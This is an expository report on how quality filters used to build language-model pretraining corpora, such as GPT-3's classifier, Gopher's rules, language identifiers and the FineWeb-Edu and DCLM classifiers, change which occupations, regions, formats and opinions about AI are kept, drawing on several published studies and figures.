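Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with three human standards of quality and found little agreement. If the filter had reliably kept better writing, that might have justified removing short personal writing.

The first comparison used 9,900 articles from news outlets that a media-rating site considered factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it considered unreliable. The filter's scores for the two groups did not differ significantly. Gururangan and colleagues report a score of 0.93 for one article from the unreliable group, which alleged that Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death by keeping them out of grocery shops. False claims about AI in the style of a news article would presumably have scored well too.

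Next they scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Essays with higher grades got only slightly higher scores (a correlation of 0.12), and the essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74. Essays on whether it is best to travel in a group with a guide averaged 0.05, possibly because candidates drew on their own experience. In a regression, a high grade added about 3 points and the question about advertisements added 67. Each question asked for an opinion, so these results also concern opinion writing, although the writers were taking an exam. Under OpenAI's rule, an essay with a score of 0.74 would have had a one in eight chance of being kept, and an essay with a score of 0.05 about one in 400.

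The third standard was the Pulitzer Prize. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and also lower than amateur fiction.

Developers might care more about whether filtered text improves a model than about how human judges rate it. OpenAI reported that filtering improved GPT-3's predictions on several kinds of text. Gao trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of Common Crawl text, filtered to different degrees with a classifier similar to OpenAI's. As the filter grew stricter, average performance on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. The strictest filter, which removed about 93% of pages, was almost never the best. Stricter filtering also made text resembling books or medical abstracts rarer, even though both are carefully written. Gao's explanation is that a high score shows similarity to the reference corpus, which is only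 a rough stand-in for quality.

### Language ideology

Gururangan's team describe the filter's preferences as a language ideology, a set of beliefs people use to explain or justify how a language works and how others use it. In *Language and Discrimination* (2020), Craft, Wright and colleagues trace this linguistics term to Michael Silverstein's work in 1979. People often leave these beliefs unspoken and treat them as common sense. A familiar example is the belief that the standard form of a language is correct and other forms are failed attempts at it.

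A classifier's reference corpus reflects the beliefs of the people who choose it. Gururangan and colleagues point out that OpenAI called its reference texts high-quality in its paper without saying what that meant. Choosing those texts assumes that a model learns more from edited, formal prose than from other writing. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) argues that such assumptions favour the English of countries such as Britain and the United States.

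Selecting text always involves some judgement of this kind, as Gururangan's team accept, so the term is not necessarily an accusation. They conclude that no corpus suits every purpose. There is a good case for preferring Wikipedia to an interview with a school-leaver if the purpose is to teach a model chemistry facts, but a much weaker one if the purpose is to learn what people think about AI. Ziems and colleagues observe that a Wikipedia standard mainly preserves neutral, semi-formal prose in the third person, and few people express their own opinions in that style.

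Because the classifier scores words, it can also favour one opinion over another of the same length and format. "Automation may displace workers" sounds more like a newspaper than "they already cut two people from my shift", though both describe the same worry. A hopeful writer who says AI will "improve productivity" may also do better than one who says "this thing saves me hours". Nobody seems to have checked which words about AI raise or lower the score, or whether worried people use more of the words that lower it. This would be fairly easy to check because the code for the copied filter is public.

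### After GPT-3

Like DeepMind's researchers, the creators of two other large datasets, RefinedWeb and Dolma, did not use a quality classifier, according to Albalak and colleagues. Others used one but changed what it selected for, for example by training it to recognise educational value. The figures for GPT-3's filter don't necessarily apply to those classifiers, which may score personal or short writing higher or lower.

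The school study was done without access to GPT-3's training data and makes no claim about how the filter affected the model's behaviour. The researchers also warn that their results may not apply to other kinds of writing, such as social media. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) later ran the same copy of the filter, along with nine other filters, on pages from 10.3 million websites, most of them by adults and organisations.

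## Ten filters tested on ten million websites

The school study suggested that a quality filter can favour writers from well-educated places. If that holds for the rest of the web, filtered text might be mostly polished, Western and expert. We can check each of these three traits on a much larger scale with the work of Lucy and colleagues, who used websites whose owners describe themselves.

### How the study identified authors

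The researchers searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for English-language sites with a page whose address contained "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio". They used that page to identify the person or organisation behind each site, then ran the filters on one other page picked at random from the same site.

Pages with "about-me" or "bio" in their web address were classed as belonging to individuals, and those with "about-us" as belonging to organisations. A classifier sorted pages with just "about" in the address, using the pronouns and personal names in the text. It scored 0.89 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The sample contained 2.6 million individuals and 7.7 million organisations.

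To extract people's roles, the team labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a small language model to pick out the words people use for themselves, such as "designer" and "mother" in "I am a designer and mother". The model reached an F1 of 0.90 and found at least one role on 78% of individuals' about pages. The analysis covers the 780 roles that appeared at least 1,000 times.

Other software searched for place names and labelled each site with the country it mentioned most often, which was possible for 63% of sites. In a hand check of 200 "about" pages, 91% of the country labels matched a place mentioned on the page, but only 79% of the sites were from or based in that country. Random errors of this kind would hide differences between places more often than create them.

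Five of the ten filters score how closely a page resembles a reference corpus. Four of these are classifiers built like the copy of GPT-3's filter, each with a different reference corpus. The fifth is a simple model of Wikipedia's word sequences that scores a page higher when it predicts the page's wording well. The other filters are Gopher's heuristic rules and four programs that estimate whether a page is in English.

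Because developers choose different cut-offs, Lucy and colleagues simulated two scenarios. The strict one keeps only the highest-scoring 10% of pages, and the lenient one removes only the lowest-scoring 10%. Gopher's rules have their own thresholds, and two of the language filters produced so many tied scores that each used the same cut-off in both scenarios. Even the strict scenario is less strict than the filtering for GPT-3. On the copy of GPT-3's filter, the top 10% of pages began at a score of 0.19, and OpenAI's rule would have kept about one in 200 pages with that score.

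### Occupations

The table gives roles near the top and bottom of each classifier's list. The rate for all pages is 10% in both columns.

| Reference corpus | Share kept in the strict scenario | Share removed in the lenient scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers 43%, data scientists 35%, software engineers 34% | Home inspectors 31%, estate agents 25% |
| GPT-3's mix of Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37%, historians 34% | Home inspectors 33%, estate agents 23% |
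| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30%, historians 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
| Wikipedia articles | Sopranos 33%, conductors 32%, composers 31% | Wedding planners 21%, dental assistants 20% |

Each classifier favours people who write about the subjects its reference corpus covers. Reddit users share many links about software and games, and Wikipedia has many articles about classical music. The Pile used a classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit, so the first row describes a filter that shaped a real dataset.

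The status of a person's occupation affected page scores much less than its field did. On all five measures of resemblance, people in more prestigious occupations tended to have higher-scoring pages, but the correlations were only 0.17 to 0.23, so prestige accounts for about 3% to 5% of the variation between roles. Salary was significantly linked to scores from only two of the ten filters.

Lucy and colleagues did not measure anyone's views, but their results matter here because software engineers and data scientists are closer to AI than most people are, and Pew found that AI experts were much more excited about AI than the public was. Suppose that people in these jobs write 20% of the pages about AI and share the views of Pew's experts, while everyone else shares the views of Pew's public. About 18% of the writing would then come from people who are more excited than concerned. A filter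 that kept 34% of the engineers' and data scientists' pages and 10% of everyone else's would raise that share to about 27%.

That example probably overstates the effect, because it assumes that the filter would treat pages about AI like the random pages in the study. Lucy's team attributed the differences between occupations largely to subject matter. Data scientists' pages do well because they are often about software, and estate agents' pages do badly because they are often about houses. An estate agent who wrote about a chatbot would use some of the data scientist's vocabulary and might get some of the same advantage. If 20% of other people's pages about AI survived instead of 10%, the excited share would rise only to about 22%. The study doesn't compare different occupations writing about the same subject, so the true gap could be smaller still.

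Vocabulary probably leaves some gap, however. The researchers compared all the pages for each role with those that used more of the role's typical words. Pages with more of these words scored higher still in roles that a filter already favoured, but the same or lower in the roles it scored lowest. A data scientist who writes about AI in the language of data science may therefore score higher for it, while an estate agent who describes what AI is doing to property listings may not.

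These classifiers favour journalists as well as programmers. The one trained on Reddit-linked pages kept 32% of correspondents' pages and 28% of reporters'. Of the study's 50 website topics, news and media did best on three of the four classifiers. Journalists write for a living but are seldom AI experts. In the study of writing about AI and health, news articles were the most negative of the five channels. A classifier that favours both programmers and reporters could therefore leave the average attitude to AI roughly unchanged while removing much of what people in other jobs wrote.

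Gopher's rules produced a different ranking. They removed 16% of counsellors' pages but 38% of pages by illustrators and concept artists. The artists' pages are often mostly pictures, and the length rule removed more pages than any other rule in the study. Image generators compete directly with these artists, so many of the artists presumably have strong opinions about AI. The rules would keep a long essay by an illustrator, but they would often remove a gallery page with a two-line note forbidding AI training.

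### Places

Several filters gave low scores to English pages from Asia. Gopher's rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 30% from Southern Asia, compared with 26% from Northern America and Northern Europe. The gap was wider for some language filters. CLD2, for example, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

Part of this is again due to subject matter, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were about industrial equipment and production, a topic that scores badly everywhere. The researchers therefore ran regressions that hold topic, length and type of author constant. Adding up their coefficients gives the gap between a page from the United States and a similar page from Asia, in standard deviations of each filter's score:

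| Filter | Advantage of the American page |
|---|---|
| English identification: CLD3 | +0.22 |
| English identification: CLD2 | +0.22 |
| English identification: fastText | +0.19 |
| English identification: langdetect | +0.10 |
| Predictability, judged by Wikipedia | +0.15 |
| Classifier: Reddit-linked pages | +0.04 |
| Classifier: pages that Wikipedia cites | −0.03 |
| Classifier: GPT-3's mix | −0.06 |
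| Classifier: Wikipedia articles | −0.16 |

The disadvantage for Asian pages comes mainly from the programs that check whether a page is in English. Three of the four quality classifiers score Asian pages slightly higher. The gaps are small, and the regressions explain at most 18% of the variation in any filter's scores.

Lucy and colleagues read some of the paragraphs that the language filters had marked as not English and found two causes. Some were in English but full of names of products, people or places from outside the English-speaking world. Others were in another language, because the author had switched languages or put a translation on the same page. Developers usually give the whole page one language score, so a few paragraphs of Chinese can cause a filter to remove the English around them.

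This result is still relevant to current pipelines because the fastText cut-off in the lenient scenario, 0.68, is close to the 0.65 that Ettinger and colleagues and several other teams use today. The study may also underestimate the loss, because it excluded every page that scored below 0.5 from the start. Language-identification models still have this problem. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, tested eight models on several kinds of text, including web pages in 109 languages, and found none that did well on all of them. They also cite earlier evidence that these models do worse on social media posts and non-standard varieties, even in English.

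People in many Asian countries are more excited about AI than Americans are, so errors of this kind probably remove some enthusiasm from a corpus. For example, a filter might remove a Malaysian blogger's whole English post praising an AI tutor because it includes a few sentences in Malay. But the overall effect on the balance of opinion would be small. About 15% of the sites with a country label were Asian. If a language filter removed 20% of their pages and 10% of everyone else's, their share would fall to just under 14%. Far more Asian opinion disappears when developers discard pages written entirely in other languages.

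The study gives little support to the idea that filters favour rich countries. A country's gross domestic product correlated weakly with its average score on three of the filters, but only because of China, which has a very large economy and low scores. Without China, the researchers found no significant correlation for any filter. Countries where English is an official language did not score clearly higher than the rest either.

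Some text from every part of the world gets through the filters. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion pages in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. All 19 regions had some pages on each of 14 cultural themes, but the amounts differed more than a hundredfold. They used only web addresses, which gave a region for 26% of pages and can't show where an author lives. They also had no count of the pages the filters removed, so the unevenness may already have been in the crawl.

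One of their comparisons suggests that American pages would be a poor replacement for lost Indian ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mix of themes in English pages linked to India differed by 0.071 from the mix in pages linked to the United States. When pages from a single place were randomly split in half, the two halves nearly always differed by less than 0.002. However, the labels for individual themes are unreliable, and matched human annotators' judgement only about a fifth of the time.

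### Individuals and organisations

Individuals' pages survived filtering more often than organisations', although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can pay for editors and professional writers. Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. In the strict scenario, the copy of GPT-3's filter kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations', which raised the individuals' share of the collection from 25% to 37%. The lenient scenario made almost no difference, because individuals had more of the best-scoring pages but almost as many of the worst.

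Many of the organisations are shops and manufacturers, whose pages often list products and specifications. But the gap also appears within topics. Individuals scored significantly higher than organisations in 92% of the topics on the copy of GPT-3's filter, and in 86% on the classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages. The exception was the classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, where individuals scored significantly higher in only 32% of the topics. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, with fewer of the common words that Gopher's rules check for.

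These filters favour continuous prose rather than professional polish. A hobbyist's essay has continuous prose, which an expensive product page often lacks. Filtering could therefore leave less enthusiasm for AI in a corpus, since companies that sell AI tools have an obvious reason to praise them, and a page of slogans and prices tends to fail. A company's long blog post about the same product would be more likely to pass.

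The individuals in this study have their own website and have written a page about themselves, so the results don't show that filters protect ordinary people's opinions. Their most common roles include artist, director, designer, photographer, founder, teacher and writer. People who only leave comments have no about page, and the study counted any readers' comments on the page randomly sampled from a newspaper's site as the newspaper's text.

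The filters gave personal blogs mixed scores. One of the 50 topics consists of sites whose about pages typically contain the words "blog", "like" and "love". The copy of GPT-3's filter put 16% of their pages in the top tenth and another 16% in the bottom tenth. The classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites put 21% in the bottom tenth, a larger share than for any other topic. A personal style may help or hurt a page depending on the reference corpus.

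Of the three descriptions, "expert" therefore fits best, if it means people in certain fields, such as software and journalism, rather than experts in general. "Western" applies mostly to the language filters. "Polished" is wrong if it means the work of organisations, though the study did not compare careful and careless writing by the same kind of author.

### Combined filters and newer ones

Lucy and colleagues tested each filter alone, but real pipelines apply several in a row, and the combined effect depends on whether the filters remove the same pages. The Wikipedia-based measure of predictability ranked topics much as fastText did (a correlation of 0.86), so using both would mostly penalise the same topics twice. The predictability measure's ranking correlated much less with that of the classifier trained on Wikipedia articles (0.38), even though both use Wikipedia as the standard for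 good writing. Combining these two filters would penalise a wider range of topics.

The crawls also end in early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, so few of the pages can be about chatbots.

Only some of the filters in the study are still in use. *FineWeb2* (2025) applies Gopher's limits on length to every language it covers, and fastText is still a standard way to select English pages, so the results for rules and language identification should apply fairly well to recent corpora. The classifiers have changed more. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) lists FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Nemotron-CC as prominent datasets that depend on classifier-based filtering, and describes classifiers trained on a large language model's ratings of how educational a page is. *Data Caricatures* (2025) includes filters based on large language models among the 16 it evaluates,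 but it covers African American Language rather than occupations or countries. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of data scientists and estate agents with the newer classifiers. A preference for educational pages might well help a data scientist who writes tutorials, but not necessarily a game developer or a war correspondent.

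## Two current quality classifiers and what they do to comments and blogs

One study measured how the quality classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, two public datasets from 2024, affect different formats, including comment sections and personal blogs. The FineWeb-Edu classifier roughly halves the share of text that comes from comment sections, while the DCLM classifier raises it by half.

### How FineWeb-Edu scores a page

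Penedo and colleagues wanted to select educational pages, but running a large language model on every page of the web would be extremely expensive. So they had a large model grade a sample, then trained a much smaller model to predict its grades.

The large model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, graded 460,000 random FineWeb pages from an early 2024 crawl from 0 to 5 on how useful they would be for teaching schoolchildren. A page gets one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains adverts. It gets another if it covers educational material in a superficial or disorganised way. The third point requires a coherent text that "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula". The last two are for pages that resemble a good textbook chapter and suit young pupils.

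The small model has two parts. An existing program, called an embedding model, converts a page into a list of numbers that represents its content. A linear regression then converts the list into a score:

score(x) = b + w · e(x)

Here e(x) is the list of numbers for page x. Training on 410,000 of Llama's grades sets the weights w and the constant b. On the other 50,000 pages, the small model's decisions about which pages scored at least 3 matched Llama's with an F1 of 0.82.

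Penedo's team rounded each page's score to a whole number before applying the minimum of 3, so a page with a raw score just above 2.5 passes. They tried several thresholds and chose 3 because it gave the best balance between performance on knowledge tests and on other benchmarks.

The grading instructions mention neither opinion nor accuracy, so a text that gives an opinion earns points only if it also teaches something. The worker's 40-word comment about the chatbot that gets orders wrong would probably score 0 or 1, because it explains nothing from a school curriculum. The 900-word explainer on how chatbots work could easily score 3. A long essay about why its author fears AI could score low or high, depending on how much it explains.

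The team chose a school level to keep Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as research abstracts. But the instructions for the third point allow ideas too complex for young pupils, so a research paper can still pass.

### How the DCLM classifier scores a page

The DCLM classifier works much like GPT-3's filter, but with a different reference corpus. It uses fastText, which assigns a list of numbers to each word and each pair of neighbouring words, averages these lists over the page, and converts the average into a probability that the page belongs with the reference texts.

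Most of the reference corpus, which serves as the standard of quality, is a chatbot's writing. The corpus combines OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4, with popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of difficult subjects.

Both parts are conversational, which probably helps comment threads. Averaging may also help short texts. GPT-3's filter added up word counts, so a longer text could score higher just by having more of the right words. An average stays the same if a text doubles in length but keeps the same mix of words. But a filter trained on GPT-4's answers may favour pages that sound like GPT-4. In writing about AI, that might mean a calm explanation of both sides rather than a blunt complaint, though this is a guess.

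There is also a less obvious way for ordinary writing to lose out. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier of this type gives page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of finding such a page in the reference corpus and p_web(x) is the probability of finding it on the unfiltered web. A page can therefore get a low score because it is typical of the web, even if it would also fit in the reference corpus. For example, suppose an explainer and a forum thread are equally likely in the reference corpus, with a value of 2 on some scale, but the explainer's value for the web is 1 and the thread's is 10. The explainer scores 0.67 and the thread scores 0.17. If many people complain about AI in similar words, the similarity itself can count against them.

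### Datasets and models that use these classifiers

Several public datasets and models depend on one or both classifiers. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that Hugging Face trained on about 11 trillion tokens. The team found that a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM worked well for its English web text. OPEN-1B, the model from September 2026, also uses FineWeb-Edu.

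*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 6.3-trillion-token dataset from NVIDIA. The team combined the DCLM classifier with two new ones, trained by FineWeb-Edu's method but on grades from different language models. Ben Allal's team adapted the approach to select mathematical pages and computer code, and *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) extends classifier filtering to languages other than English.

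Penedo and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 used educational classifiers on their private data. But companies often keep their filtering methods secret, so we can't tell how closely the filters behind the leading commercial models resemble the two classifiers in this section.

### Retention by format

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) measures what these quality classifiers keep by sorting web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. The researchers had a very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, label a sample of pages, and trained small classifiers to imitate its labels. They applied these topic and format classifiers to 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already passed heuristic filters and deduplication. Then they used each quality classifier to select the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the text.

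They published each format's share of the text before and after filtering. Comment sections made up 8.3% of the original 200 billion tokens (16.6 billion) and 4.4% of the 30 billion tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier selected (1.3 billion), so the classifier kept about 8% of the text in comment sections. The last two columns of the table come from the same calculation for each format.

| Format | Share before | Share after FineWeb-Edu | Share after DCLM | Kept by FineWeb-Edu | Kept by DCLM |
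|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 8% | 22% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 11% | 17% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2% | 9% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 11% | 7% |
| Organisations' news and announcements | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 11% | 3% |
| Essays, editorials and other professional non-fiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% | 31% | 25% |
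| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 63% | 29% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 54% | 27% |

Academic writing is nearly seven times as likely as a comment section to survive FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but only slightly more likely to survive DCLM's. The choice between these two popular filters therefore matters more to commenters than the choice to use a classifier at all.

Both classifiers roughly double the share of professional non-fiction, which includes newspaper editorials. The FineWeb-Edu classifier keeps professional non-fiction about four times as often as comments, so it does not remove text simply for being opinion. It would tend to keep a columnist's opinion of AI and drop the opinions of readers who discuss the column on a forum.

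Both classifiers give user reviews low scores, and FineWeb-Edu's removes almost all of them. Reviews of chatbots and AI apps are one of the few places where ordinary users publicly judge a particular AI product, and their judgments can be favourable or hostile.

Most of the older classifiers favoured news sites, but DCLM's cuts the share of news articles by more than half and the share of organisations' own news by more than 80%. In the research on AI and health, news articles mentioned risks more often than any other channel did, while a company's announcement of its new AI product is presumably enthusiastic. The DCLM classifier may therefore remove a lot of journalists' caution about AI as well as a lot of companies' optimism.

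Wettig and colleagues measured only what happens to text that reaches the classifier. Heuristic rules and deduplication had already cut their collection from 1.64 trillion tokens to 200 billion, and would usually have removed a short comment on its own page. A rate of 22% therefore overstates a comment's chance of getting from the crawl to the finished dataset.

The labels also apply to whole pages, so a long article with a few comments underneath probably counts as news. Some labels are also wrong. Where Llama assigned a format with high confidence, the small classifier's label matched Llama's 92% of the time on average, but only about 81% of the time for the worst format. Such errors could matter most for small categories such as user reviews.

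### Topics

Topic also makes a large difference to what the classifiers keep. FineWeb-Edu's classifier raises the share of text about science and technology from 4.1% to 15.8% and cuts the share about social life from 4.8% to 1.3%. DCLM's classifier changes these shares less, to 8.4% and 4.4%. Text about education and jobs, which the study counts as a single topic, rises from 5.5% to 8.7% with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and falls to 3.5% with DCLM's.

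Pages about AI could fall under any of these topics. If the effects of topic and format multiplied, FineWeb-Edu's classifier would keep about 31% of comments on science and technology and 2% of comments on social life. A forum thread about how chatbots work would then be much more likely to survive than one about a friend who talks only to a chatbot.

The effects can't multiply exactly, because the same calculation gives a retention rate of more than 200% for academic writing about science. But the direction is plausible, so 8% could be too low for comments on the technical side of AI and too high for comments on its place in people's lives.

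### From formats to opinions

These figures make it possible to estimate how a filter might change the balance of opinion. Let q(k) be format k's share of the text about AI before filtering, and a(k) its amplification, which is its share of the whole corpus after filtering divided by its share before. Multiplying each share by its amplification and rescaling so that the results add up to 1 gives the new shares:

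q′(k) = q(k) · a(k) / Σⱼ q(j) · a(j)

If w(k) is the proportion of format k that expresses wariness about AI, then the wary share of the filtered text is

W′ = Σₖ q′(k) · w(k)

Suppose that only comments and articles discuss AI, where "articles" means academic writing and knowledge articles together, and that 60% of the text in comments and 20% of the text in articles is wary of AI. These two percentages are invented, but the sizes of the formats come from Wettig's team.

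| | Comments | Articles | Wary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 8.3 | 6.3 | **43%** |
| After FineWeb-Edu | 4.4 | 24.9 | **26%** |
| After DCLM | 12.4 | 11.8 | **40%** |

(The figures for comments and articles are percentages of the whole corpus.)

FineWeb-Edu's classifier reduces the wary share of the corpus from 43% to 26%, even though its scores don't depend on the opinions expressed. DCLM's classifier reduces the wary share slightly because, although it increases comments' share of the whole corpus, it increases articles' share more.

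The example exaggerates the effect because it leaves out most of the formats in which people discuss AI. If we add personal blogs, news articles and professional non-fiction, and assume that 45% of the text in each is wary, the wary share falls from 44% to 37% with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and from 44% to 43% with DCLM's. Blogs are such a large part of the web that attitudes in them could matter more than those in comments.

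The direction of the change also depends entirely on the invented percentages. If 20% of the comments and 60% of the articles were wary, FineWeb-Edu's classifier would raise the wary share from 37% to 54%. The polls of experts and the public make the original percentages more plausible, but the Reddit posts in the health study were close to neutral.

The calculation also assumes that writing about AI is spread across formats in the same way as other writing, which is unlikely for a technical subject with a very large academic literature. It further assumes that wary and hopeful text survive at the same rate within each format. This would fail if, for example, hopeful commenters tended to explain how a tool works while worried ones described what had happened to them. Separating the effect of their style from the effect of their content would require testing the same content rewritten in another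 style.

Wettig and colleagues created WebOrganizer, a set of labels for topic and format but not attitude. They have released the labelled corpus, so other researchers could label its pages about AI by attitude and replace the invented percentages with real ones.

### How well filtered models predict ordinary writing

Researchers can also check what filtering removes by testing how well the resulting models predict ordinary text. The usual measure is perplexity:

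perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 12 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it had picked from 12 equally likely tokens each time, so lower is better.

Wettig and colleagues trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on equal amounts of text and tested them on pages held back from the corpus before classifier filtering. The model trained on a random sample had a perplexity of 12.1, compared with 14.7 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection and 14.0 for the one trained on DCLM's. The models trained on filtered text were therefore worse at predicting ordinary web text.

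To separate the effect of the topic and format mix from the effect of page selection, the researchers then trained more models on text with the same mix as each filtered set, but with pages picked at random within each topic and format. These models had perplexities of 12.9 for FineWeb-Edu's mix and 12.5 for DCLM's. The change in mix therefore accounts for less than a third of the rise in perplexity for FineWeb-Edu and about a fifth for DCLM. The rest comes from which pages the classifier picks within each topic and format.

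FineWeb-Edu's classifier keeps the 8% of comment-section text that looks most like teaching material, so the comments that survive are probably unusual. A corpus could have the natural proportion of comments and still lack the kind that most people write.

Penedo and colleagues ran a similar comparison on separate sources of text. They compared models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on FineWeb, which had passed heuristic filters but no quality classifier:

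| Test text | Perplexity, trained on FineWeb | Perplexity, trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets associated with white Americans | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets associated with African Americans | 246.9 | 575.1 |
| Academic papers (the peS2o collection) | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Academic papers (arXiv) | 32.3 | 23.4 |

The educational filter made academic papers easier to predict and social media harder. Predictions worsened most for the tweets associated with African Americans, which the FineWeb models already predicted worst. But perplexity measures familiarity with a way of writing, so a model that predicts tweets poorly could still have learned the opinions in them from other sources.

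DCLM does better on this kind of test. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained very small models (160 million parameters) on seven public datasets and tested them on Paloma, a collection that includes Reddit, Twitter, code and academic text. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu had the worst perplexity, at 66.3. The DCLM model scored 42.2, better than the FineWeb model's 54.3. Only a model trained on an equal mixture of all seven datasets did better, at 41.2. So a quality classifier doesn't necessarily make a model worse at handling varied writing, although it may if it judges text by how closely it resembles a school lesson.

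Mansour and Heckel also trained a program to tell whether a passage came from C4, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu, and it was right 94% of the time. Such programs could also tell from a language model's output which dataset the model had been trained on. So at least some of a filter's effects on style and subject matter reach the model's output.

### The case for filtering

Developers accept these losses because filtering makes training much more efficient. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* notes that a model trained on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu performed about as well as models trained on 350 billion unfiltered tokens. When Penedo's team trained models on 350 billion tokens of each dataset, filtering raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school and university subjects, from 33% to 37%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the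 score rose from 46% to 57%.

In the experiments by Wettig and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.2%. But it lowered the score on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday description, from 57.5% to 56.0%. It also lowered the score on a test of reasoning about social situations from 49.9% to 47.9%. DCLM's classifier raised the scores on both tests and had a higher average, 55.1%.

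That result weakens the argument that comments must be removed to improve quality. DCLM's selection had the better average score and contained almost three times as much text from comment sections. Wettig's team searched for the mix of formats that would do best on MMLU, and the resulting mix had 8.7% comments and 26.4% personal blogs, both slightly above their natural shares. It also had much more academic writing, mostly in place of product pages and news, and no user reviews.

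Nait Saada and colleagues give a reason why filters may not need to imitate a reference corpus strictly. They trained models on web text filtered with several reference corpora, including the combination that DCLM uses. Stricter filtering usually improved benchmark scores, but beyond a certain point it made the models worse at predicting most of the reference corpora. If filtering worked by finding text like the reference corpus, the models should also have become better at predicting that corpus. The researchers conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text at scale.

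If they are right, a developer could remove spam and gibberish and keep far more ordinary writing, though this doesn't follow directly from their results. Accuracy on school science questions generally kept rising as the filter became stricter, which suggests that removing mediocre text helped too, not just removing the worst. The models were also small, at 350 million parameters, and the researchers made sure the models never ran out of fresh text.

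Looser filters have a practical use in larger training runs, which otherwise run out of text. Su and colleagues argue that removing 90% of the data suits short runs but not runs of 15 trillion tokens, such as Llama 3.1's. They estimate that after near-duplicates are removed, FineWeb-Edu has only 0.2 trillion tokens and DCLM has 1 trillion, so a long run would have to repeat the same pages many times. Earlier research found that the benefit of repetition shrinks after about four passes.

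Nemotron-CC has 4.4 trillion unique tokens of real text. On MMLU, a model trained on 1 trillion tokens from a mix based on it scored 53.0%, and one that used DCLM instead scored 53.4%. Another model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost half of them from Nemotron-CC, scored 70.3%, compared with 65.3% for the Llama 3.1 model of the same size. The web pages in its first 9 trillion tokens included some of medium quality, while those in the last 6 trillion were all of high quality. A comment with a middling score could therefore appear early in training but not at the end.

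### Combining classifiers and changing thresholds

Su and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers select mostly different pages. In one crawl from 2021, at least one of the two rated 11.4 million pages as high quality. Both selected 10.1% of these pages, FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone selected 35.4%, and DCLM's alone selected 54.4%. DCLM's classifier also selected about 22% of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's selected. Since DCLM's classifier rates roughly 11% of text as high quality, that is only about twice the overlap we would expect by chance.

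The classifiers also differ in which sites they select, and only 368 websites are in the top thousand for both. Dictionaries, encyclopedias and NASA rank high for FineWeb-Edu's classifier. DCLM's selected more than twice as many pages from the blog host WordPress than FineWeb-Edu's did, and many from LiveJournal, another blogging site, and from magazines and newspapers such as *The Atlantic* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The site of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, is in the top thousand only for FineWeb-Edu's, and the message board 4channel only for DCLM's. People discuss AI on both sites, presumably in very different terms.

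Because the classifiers disagree so much, combining them can keep a lot of text that one alone would discard. Su's team ranked every page with three classifiers and used the best of its three ranks, so a blog post that scored low on educational value could still pass if it resembled a good Reddit answer. This method rated 25% of the text as high quality, while each classifier alone rated 9% to 14% that way. The average benchmark score was also slightly higher than with any single classifier.

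They also stopped applying heuristic filters to pages that a classifier had rated highly, after finding that those filters removed 18% of the high-quality text. This change should preserve some well-written pages with odd punctuation or many short lines.

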